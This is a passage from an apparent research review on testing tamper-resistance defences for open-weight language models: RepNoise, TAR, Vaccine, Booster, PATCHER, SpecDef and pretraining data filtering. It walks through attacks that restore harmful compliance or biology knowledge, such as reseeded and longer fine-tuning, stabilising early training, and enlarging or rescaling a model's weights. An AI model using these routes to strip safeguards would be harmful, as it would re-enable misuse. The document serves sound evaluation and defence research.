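Fine-tuning on the same examples in a different order produces slightly different weights. Researchers usually shuffle the examples with a random seed, a number that fixes the order, so that they can repeat a run exactly. Qi and colleagues reran the original attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models five times each, using the original code and data and changing little except the order of the examples.

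The published scores were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so neither team had misreported its results, but the range was very wide. Before any attack, TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio. Two of the three attacks that Qi and colleagues reran had failed completely in the original paper, and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the worst of five runs, each attack raised it above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score. Che and colleagues' much shorter attacks had raised it only to 36%. With RepNoise, the worst run in two of the three attack settings also left the model about as harmful as the undefended one.

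An attacker can keep the best of many runs, so a defence that usually works may offer little protection. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* runs succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attack succeeds one time in five, a reviewer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and passing the model. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries it 20 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating an attack requires the weights, computing power and patience, but no knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

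The attack code also affected the results. Qi and colleagues found a mistake in the RepNoise team's own fine-tuning program. It trained the model to predict the whole of each example, including the question and the filler that pads short examples to a standard length, instead of only the answer. When they used a standard, widely tested program with the same data and settings, the attack worked more consistently and left the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. They also found that 75% of the test questions appeared among the examples used for the defence and the attack. After building new sets with no overlap, they still saw no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

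TAR was also easier to break with the standard program. A small change to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the updates varies over a run, turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that succeeded consistently. The new attack needed about as much computing power as the old one.

A reviewer who relies on a developer's test program can therefore repeat its mistakes, and a badly built attack makes a defence look strong. Reading the program helped Qi and colleagues find the error, but a reviewer with the weights could have avoided it by writing an independent attack. This mattered especially for TAR, because a fault in the software could override the user's chosen seed. Someone who changed only the seed in the published program might have seen the same result each time and taken this as a sign of robustness. Qi and colleagues got around the fault by shuffling the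 examples before the program loaded them.

Averages can also hide a failure. Of TAR's 28 test attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used the parameter-efficient method that largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and the other two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 31%. That looks like a success, but any attacker who knows about the two more effective attacks will use one of them. Qi and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of attacks and reporting the worst result over several seeds.

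### Biology text in the wrong dataset

Some of TAR's problems appeared before anyone changed the model's weights. The standard WMDP-Bio test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The first TAR model scored 24% on this test. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the format that Llama 3 uses for conversations, let the model reply freely, and had people and another language model read its answers. The score rose above 45%. Even on the standard test, adding only the marker that opens a text raised the score to 40%.

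Anyone who could query the model and control the input format could have discovered this, but explaining it required information about the training. After releasing the first model, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a general set of instructions and answers in their retain set contained a significant amount of the material they wanted the model to forget, so one part of the training had been preserving what another part was removing. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings. When Qi and colleagues tested the new biology model, its score stayed between 24% and 28% in every format they tried.

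The table compares the original Llama model with the two TAR models on some of the tests that Qi and colleagues ran. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of writing is according to GPT-2, a small older model. A high value here usually means the text is garbled.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Retrained TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, standard format | 71% | 24% | 28% |
| WMDP-Bio, with opening marker | 73% | 40% | 24% |
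| School mathematics | 74% | 2% | 5% |
| Programming | 55% | 4% | 21% |
| Harmful requests answered | 22% | 58% | 32% |
| Perplexity on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The retrained model no longer revealed biology knowledge under a different format, but it often produced nonsense when asked basic questions, such as what microbiology is. Both TAR models had lost nearly all their ability in school mathematics, and both complied with general harmful requests more often than the original did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may have weakened the older refusal training. A reviewer with query access could have found all these side effects by testing more widely than the developers had.

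Cleaning the data also did not establish that the safeguard was durable. Qi and colleagues used the retrained model in their repeated fine-tuning attacks, and it still exceeded 60%. Training information made it possible to identify the cause of one failure and repair it, but a reviewer who heard only about the repair could easily have become too confident in the safeguard as a whole.

Following up the retest, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the software fault had affected their training as well as their tests. As a result, the test attacks had presented examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used in training. The original tests had therefore measured resistance to familiar orders, and new orders exposed the variation that Qi and colleagues had seen. Outsiders could have observed this variation by fine-tuning with the examples in a new order, but they couldn't have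 learned its cause from the weights.

After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues found that results varied from one order to another in attacks of 1,000 steps, but that the defence held consistently for 500 steps under nearly all their attacks. The retest changed how they tested the defence, and their revised paper uses 26 attacks, each 500 steps long by default and averaged over three seeds. TAR's average score after attack is now 35%, and RMU's is 65%. Their paper and Qi and colleagues' paper both appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

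### Why TAR failed

Qi and colleagues also plotted what happened during fine-tuning to see why TAR stopped some attacks and not others. In the attacks that tended to fail, the model's errors jumped in the first few steps. The gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, were very large then too. Qi and colleagues suspect the resulting updates were large enough to wreck the model before it could relearn anything.

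If this is right, TAR worked partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, and an attacker could defeat it by keeping the start stable, which people who train models commonly do anyway. When Qi and colleagues did this, the jump mostly disappeared and the attack recovered most of the biology score in every run. The explanation is partly conjecture because they did not rule out every other effect of the change, but the attack it suggested did work.

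Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their first choice of loss, where the attacker's errors rose early and then fell. They changed the loss to prevent this, and their plots of simulated attacks suggested that the change had worked. A reviewer who knew this history would have had good reason to examine the first steps of any new attack. But Qi and colleagues found the instability with access to the weights alone, by fine-tuning the released model and recording its errors and gradients.

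Researchers had met a similar problem years earlier in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the classifier's gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR whose inventors had claimed security against attackers who could see the whole model. Seven relied on gradients that were useless or misleading to an attacker. Such a defence stops the usual attacks but leaves the classifier vulnerable, and Athalye and colleagues developed ways around each type of these defences.

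After that, researchers came to expect adaptive tests of new defences, but even these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful tuning to its target. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, co-wrote both papers and the retest of RepNoise and TAR.

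The comparison with image classifiers supports giving reviewers a description of the defence, since they can't tailor an attack to something they don't understand. It is less clear how much more they need. Like RepNoise and TAR, the classifiers' defences were published methods, so the testers began with a full account of how each was supposed to work. A reviewer of a company's unpublished safeguard would not have that account. The retest can't show whether Qi and colleagues would have found the unstable start, or how long it would have taken them, if they had received only the weights and a promise that the model resisted tampering.

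### Whether the knowledge was gone

Both teams described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on data that, in their view, could not put the information back. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text from the retain set restored most of its WMDP-Bio score. In some runs, fine-tuning a TAR model on biology text also restored its chemistry and cybersecurity scores, although that text was very unlikely to have taught it those subjects.

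The result from TAR's retain set is a little weaker than it first appears. Tamirisa and colleagues made both the forget set and this part of the retain set from biology text, using another language model to sort passages by whether they concerned cellular biology. That is a rough way to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge, and some retained passages may have helped with the test questions. A reviewer would need to know how the developers sorted the data to judge how much of the recovery was relearning and how much was knowledge the model had never lost. The recovery in chemistry and cybersecurity is harder to explain as new learning.

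The subject of the fine-tuning data also matters. In the revised TAR paper, fine-tuning on economics raised the model's economics score from 60% to 65% but its WMDP-Bio score only from 28% to 30%. TAR may therefore keep customers from accidentally removing the safeguard when they adapt the model to unrelated work, even if it does not stop a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues consider such limited protection worthwhile as long as the developer is clear about the limits.

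### Claims with stated limits

Their main advice to developers is to claim no more than they have tested. A developer should state which changes to the weights a safeguard covers, then search thoroughly for attacks within those limits. This is the point of their comparison with the TL-15 rating for safes. For TAR, such a claim might cover an attacker who fine-tunes all the weights for up to 500 steps on biology text. A reviewer could test that claim, and a government deciding whether to rely on it would know that it excluded parameter-efficient fine-tuning and longer attacks.

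A robustness claim can state the attacker's limits and still be false. Rosati and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues had both described what their attackers could do, and Qi and colleagues broke both safeguards with attacks that stayed within those descriptions. A claim with stated limits is still easier to check than a broader one because it leaves fewer attacks untried, but the reviewer has to vary the random seeds and the software.

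Limits can also exclude the attacks that matter most. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because anyone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. A developer who rated a safeguard only against fine-tuning would leave out some of the easiest attacks.

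## Fifteen defences and an attacker who trains for longer

TAR and RepNoise failed partly because their results depended on random seeds and software, which more careful testing could have revealed before release. Even careful testing can't rule out a longer attack, because a developer must finish a defence before publishing the weights, and an attacker can then train for longer than the developer ever tried. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, according to a review that *TamperBench* cites, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred in outsiders' tests.

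In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) worked out what kind of attacker each of fifteen defences assumes, which requires knowing each defence's method. They then attacked six of the defences with the same plain fine-tuning run, which requires only the weights and some harmful text.

### Two aims and four templates

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still competent, so a defence can work by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen defences mainly try to stop fine-tuning from producing harmful behaviour, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three aim at self-destruction, where the attacker can make the model harmful but its general abilities are supposed to collapse in the process.

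The defences also follow four templates, which differ in what the developer trains the model to withstand. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, *L*<sub>align</sub>, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well.

In the robust-basin template, the developer trains the model to keep behaving well when something disturbs its weights or activations slightly. The main term to minimise is

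$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta),$$

where θ is the model's weights and Δ is a set of disturbances whose size the developer limits in advance. A defence called Vaccine disturbs the activations. Another, VAA, disturbs the weights and gives extra attention to the refusals that the model forgets most easily. This template assumes an attacker who stays within Δ, but fine-tuning moves the weights a little further with every step, so a long enough run can leave the protected region.

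The information-removal template covers RepNoise and other methods that try to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. These methods scramble the activations the model has at release, but further training can produce new ones.

The look-ahead template, which includes TAR, simulates an attack during training:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

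The penalty *R* is high if the attacked model θ′ has a property the developer wants to prevent. Booster simulates one harmful step and penalises any progress the attacker makes. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it penalises the attacked model for remaining useful and trains it to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The template assumes that the real attack will resemble the simulated one and last about as long.

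In the coupling template, the developer ties harmful progress to damage elsewhere without simulating an attack. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*<sub>c</sub> the gradient of the loss on general tasks, *L*<sub>c</sub>. After an attacker takes a small step of size η,

$$L_c(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx L_c(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

A defence called SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so a step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at other tasks. SDD is meant to have the same effect, and trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text. The approximation in the formula holds only for a small step from the released weights. After many steps, the gradients have changed and may no longer point in opposite directions.

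Zloczower and colleagues predicted from these assumptions that a defence which holds early in an attack will weaken as the attack goes on.

### Three passes over the same data

The researchers tested Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method called SAM-unlearning on four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The six defences cover every template except information removal. The attack trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers for three epochs, or passes over the data, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The researchers also attacked the four undefended models in the same way. At 21 points in each run, they measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful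 it would be to someone making the request.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so six quite different defences made almost no difference. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

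The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence against the defences than it sounds, because harmful fine-tuning makes undefended models more harmful too, and some of the rises were tiny. The close match with the undefended Llama-3.1 is stronger evidence. Extra training also mattered less than one might expect, since in most runs harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. This suggests that many of the defences did little to delay the rise.

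VAA on Zephyr was the exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence lowered the model's capability. Before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, and after the attack at the highest learning rate it scored 0.378.

In some other runs the attacker gained harmfulness but lost capability. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest rate and then fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to chance on four-option questions. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of capability collapse, but it did less well on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

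Each run used a single seed, which is a real weakness given how much the seed had affected results for TAR and RepNoise. Zloczower and colleagues also had to adapt some of the methods. SAM-unlearning was originally used to remove biology knowledge, but here it had to suppress harmful answers in general, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it works for its original purpose.

### What the long attack could settle

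This attack wasn't tailored to any of the defences, so a reviewer who had the weights but knew nothing about the training could have run it. The results would have been enough to reject a claim of durability for most of the defended models. The reviewer might only have lacked the undefended model for comparison. Zloczower and colleagues could download theirs, but a company that defends its model before release may never have published the undefended version.

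Testing alone is not enough to judge the robustness of VAA on Zephyr. A reviewer with the weights would see low harmfulness throughout three epochs of attack training but would have no basis for predicting the result of a fourth. If the reviewer also knew that VAA trains against weight changes of limited size, they would know that the method gives no reason to expect protection against larger ones. Zloczower and colleagues decline to say that VAA would survive a longer attack.

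Knowing the template has limits too. A reviewer who knows it can predict that protection will wear off, but not after how many steps, and can't use it to explain why VAA held on Zephyr but not on Llama-3.1. The template is more useful for finding flaws in an argument than for building a sound one. Still, a developer who claims that a safeguard will survive an untested budget needs some argument about how the method behaves at that budget, and a reviewer can't judge that argument without knowing the method.

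### Searching through many attacks

A reviewer who doesn't know the training method might try to compensate by running many attacks. *TamperBench* is the best evidence for this approach. It tests 21 open models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine attacks. These include fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and one attack on the model's activations. For each model and attack, a program tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth.

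Without that limit, the search ignored capability, and one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The automatic judge still scored the resulting model as harmful, but such a model would probably be of little help to anyone.

Even with the limit in place, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The researchers then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Booster and SDD, two of the methods that Zloczower and colleagues tested, scored within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

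The researchers also tested whether better settings could make the defences work, tuning Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weakened attack with few steps and little harmful data. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences. As one would expect from the look-ahead template, the protection held against an attack like the ones the developer had prepared for but failed against a stronger one.

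The search made no use of how any defence worked, so it is a good substitute for that knowledge when looking for failures. It is a poorer substitute when a model passes, because all 360 attempts (nine attacks with 40 settings each) come from one catalogue, which developers can also read and could train against. TAR had already become much more resistant to one kind of attack after its inventors added that attack to its training, but this did not show how it would fare against others.

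Standard tests also leave room for judgement. In *TamperBench*, the published TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below that of the undefended model, although its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, ranked TAR last of eleven models. They measure a model every 100 steps during an attack and add up

$$\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

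where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong. Multiplying the two punishes TAR for its lost abilities. It also rewards any model that knows little biology and does well elsewhere, with or without a safeguard, and first place went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering. A reviewer who sees only the ranking could mistake ignorance of biology for a durable safeguard.

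A search over fine-tuning attacks can also miss attacks that need less compute. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) broke defences against fine-tuning without doing any fine-tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, as did the experiments in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

### Preparing for a longer attack

If look-ahead defences fail because the simulated attacks are too short, the obvious remedy is to simulate longer ones. TAR makes this expensive because it runs a new simulated attack for every adjustment to the model. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), spreads the cost. It runs an attack of several hundred steps, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses that change for as many as 1,000 steps of defensive training. The loss is

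$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where *L*<sub>safe</sub> measures how badly the model predicts safe answers to harmful questions. The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and with the attacker's change added.

The paper supports the idea with a proof about the direction in which the defender adjusts the weights. The proof puts an upper limit on how far this direction can be from the ideal one, and the limit shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. The proof assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data. It also doesn't show how many resources a successful attack would take, so it can't support a claim that the safeguard will last.

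The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights and attacks of 2,000 steps. When the attack data came from the same collection as the simulated attacks, the attacked PATCHER model complied with 18% of harmful requests on one test, against 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. Vaccine, Booster and TAR did no better than ordinary safety training. When the harmful data came from a second collection, the PATCHER model complied with 37% of requests, against 70% for ordinary training. Most of the protection was lost with a third collection, where the rates were 71% and 76%.

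Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps improved the defence quickly, but further steps helped less and less. PATCHER is an advance against familiar attacks, but a longer simulation does not make up for an attacker using unfamiliar data. A reviewer would want to know which collection the developer had used, to test the model with a different one.

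### Bounds on the attacker's cost

A mathematical lower bound on the cost of an attack would settle what no number of tests can. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what such a bound would have to guarantee. Let τ(θ; *a*) be the number of training steps that attack *a* needs to bring the model's loss on harmful material down to a chosen level. A certificate is a number *B*, calculated from the released model, such that

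$$B \le \tau(\theta; a) \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ in } A.$$

The certificate covers only the attacks in *A*, so it is worth as much as the threat model behind it.

Rosati and colleagues prove that showing the harmful information is gone does not provide such a bound. In one of their examples, a model receives +1 or −1 and should repeat it. The model multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, and the developer releases it with *w* = 0. It now always outputs 0, so the developer could truthfully say that its output contains no information about the right answer. But the squared-error loss is ½(*w* − 1)², whose slope at *w* = 0 is −1, so an attacker could move *w* to 1 and make the model perfect with one training step of size 1.

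Other researchers have tried to base a bound on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed linear models using the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A large κ gives the loss the shape of a long, narrow valley, in which simple training methods tend to move slowly. For a bowl-shaped loss with its lowest point at θ*, a standard result is

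$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2.$$

With κ = 1,000, the right-hand side is still about 90% of its starting value after 100 steps. But this is only the maximum distance the attacker can have left, and a defender needs to know the minimum. An attacker who arrives after three steps also satisfies the inequality. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and derives a lower bound, which shows that an attack must be slow if κ is large and the gradients the attacker meets along the way are small. The paper's defence, BECON, trains the model to meet both conditions.

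This is closer to what a reviewer needs, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent with a limited step size and a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models don't have. The bound also depends on the gradients along the attacker's whole route, whereas BECON shapes them around the released weights. Zloczower and colleagues describe how such a defence could fail if the attacker's training moves slowly through a flat region, then speeds up in a steeper one. BECON also relies on low-compute estimates of curvature, so using it does not by itself prove that a model meets the theorem's conditions.

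*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger defence, SpecDef, and a proof of its limits. SpecDef rewrites a few of the model's weight matrices to greatly increase the curvature of the loss, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. The model gives the same answers, but ordinary fine-tuning steps are now large enough to break it. With SpecDef at high strength, an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B broke down at every learning rate tested before it could recover its biology knowledge. With each of the ten earlier defences in the comparison, the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio at one or more learning rates. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also failed to get around SpecDef at high strength.

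This model might well have passed a broad search over standard fine-tuning attacks. But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and they demonstrate it on WMDP-Bio. The enlargement needed grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so making the defence a thousand times stronger adds only a fixed amount to it. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse and do not claim security against a skilled attacker.

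SpecDef is good evidence that a wide search does not fully replace knowledge of the method. In this case, though, a careful reviewer would find a clue in the weights, because the researchers did not try to hide the extra layers and extreme values.

To check a claimed bound, a reviewer needs to know which weights the attacker may train under the proof's assumptions, with what algorithm and step sizes, and whether the attacker may rewrite the model first, which is easy to overlook. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some weights of a small unlearned model without changing its outputs. In a single comparison, this cut the training needed to recover the lost skill from 280 steps to 25. A bound calculated for the original weights would not have covered that attack.

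The reviewer also needs the harmful data on which the developer measured curvature and gradients, since a bound for one dataset may not hold for another. The reviewer needs some reason to believe that the proof's assumptions hold throughout an attack, too. With the weights and the data, the reviewer can repeat the measurements on the released model and during a few trial attacks. For untried attacks, the reviewer must rely on the proof and on how well the method fits the proof's assumptions. A company could disclose the method, the proof and the data behind the bound without revealing how it pretrained the model.

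## Models that never read the dangerous text

RepNoise, TAR and SpecDef all start with a model already trained on the dangerous material and are meant to stop an attacker from recovering it. Data filtering removes that material before training, so if the filter works, the attacker should have nothing to recover. Lee and colleagues' oracle, which had never been trained on the unwanted skill, learned it slowly, but the model was tiny and the skill was easy to separate from other skills. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the same holds for biology in models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch.

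### Filtering 410 million documents

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for 6,178 terms that a language model had picked out of the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This stage takes little compute and cleared about 92% of the documents. Then a small language model trained as a classifier scores the remaining documents, and the program discards those above a threshold. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

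Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage, called annealing, which contained more scientific papers and worked questions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. The weak filter does the same for the web text, but in the annealing stage it keeps flagged documents that the classifier labels harmless.

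| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, hard-to-guess questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45% | 43% | 45% |

In the version with hidden options, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answers. The filtered models scored close to chance (25%) on this version and about ten points above chance when they could see the options. They may have retained some knowledge of biology, or the options may still have contained clues. O'Brien and colleagues checked that the low scores did not come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests. Extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered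 models by about two points each.

The unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, against 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a commercial model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, the researchers applied two unlearning methods to the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting. The other added training against disturbances to the model's activations. Before any tampering, the unlearned and filtered models performed about equally. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden, so a reviewer who could only query the models would have had little reason to prefer either.

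The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this better than the unlearned ones by more than an order of magnitude. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text that wasn't specifically about biology. This soon made circuit breaking stop working, a sign that the knowledge was still there, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

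This is the best evidence so far that a model's training data matters to reviewers. Two models can get similar scores, yet an attacker could restore dangerous knowledge to one with whatever text is at hand and would need a large specialist collection for the other. Computing power is a minor obstacle in both cases, since the longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates what an attacker would spend, because it includes writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. However, material about real weapons would be harder to collect than this proxy material. The researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

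The attack also used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, which the researchers themselves say isn't a very large amount.

### What filtering does not prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the abstract was supplied, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model, including those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that came with the abstract. The researchers note that people who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That limits the danger for simple facts, though a model might still save a novice a lot of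 work interpreting the paper.

Filtering also seems to do little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers tested two smaller models from another team, one of which had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The researchers' explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn to comply from almost any text because compliance requires no special knowledge. If they are right, a developer's statement that it filtered the training data is evidence about what the model knows, but very weak evidence about whether it will refuse.

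### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous material may fill only part of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this using medicine as a harmless stand-in and models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. More than three quarters of all documents contained at least one medical token. Removing whole documents therefore discards useful text and still leaves some medical text in the training data.

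The experiments tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. In masking, the model sees a medical word but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. An unfiltered model needed only about a seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, and about a thirtieth to match the largest model trained with document filtering. These figures measure how little medicine the filtered models learned, not how durable the filtering is, which depends on what an attacker would have to spend to undo it.

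To measure durability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, took the fewest tokens to undo. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many, masking three times as many, and removal 13 times as many. RMU had made the model far worse at medical text than any of the filters had, but most of that effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

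The ratio of 1.5 for document filtering is far below the order of magnitude in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Medicine is a broader subject and appears in more ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues set their filter to catch nearly everything, while Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed text against false alarms. The measures also differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, which may not help it answer questions. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who knows only that a developer filtered whole documents can't tell whether to expect a ratio of 1.5 or 10.

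### Questions to ask about a filter

A reviewer would first need to know what the developer was trying to remove. *Deep Ignorance* took its list of filter terms from the same collection of papers that it used for both the test questions and the attack. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it made the filter match the test unusually well. A company would be targeting hazards that no public test fully covers, and it would have to decide for itself what to remove. Rathi and Radford, for example, counted virology as medicine but not epidemiology. A model trained with the equivalent filter for weapons could do badly on questions about viruses and still know a good deal about how diseases spread.

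The reviewer would also need to know the filter's recall, the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. On a labelled sample, the keyword stage in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. How many dangerous documents get through at 98% recall depends on how many there were to catch. If a collection of web text held a million, the filter would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. A model trained on that text would see them scattered among hundreds of millions of other documents, so it would learn less from them than from a concentrated attack, but it might still learn something.

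These rates are also estimates. The labelled sample consisted largely of scientific papers, machine-written variations on them and web pages that another model had labelled, so the error rate on the open web is less certain. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and discarding more text, though this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. The threshold therefore matters as much as the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues released one model whose filter had a much laxer threshold and removed only 0.9% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed, yet a company could truthfully describe either model as filtered.

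Finally, the reviewer would need to know which stages of training the filter covered. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, measured by computing power, in models of up to 521 million weights. Late stages also matter because developers often save their best scientific text for them. Academic sources made up about 30% of the annealing data in *Deep Ignorance*, so a filter that covered only the web text could have missed the most concentrated biology in the training data. The same risk applies to fine-tuning data, as the contaminated retain set in the first TAR model showed.

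A company could answer most of these questions with a definition, a few percentages and a list of stages, which would not amount to a recipe. The removed documents are more sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed text as a precaution, because it would give attackers a ready-made collection of dangerous documents that they otherwise lack. A reviewer could examine samples under supervision, but checking that the filter ran as described is a separate and harder problem.

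### Training against a subject during pretraining

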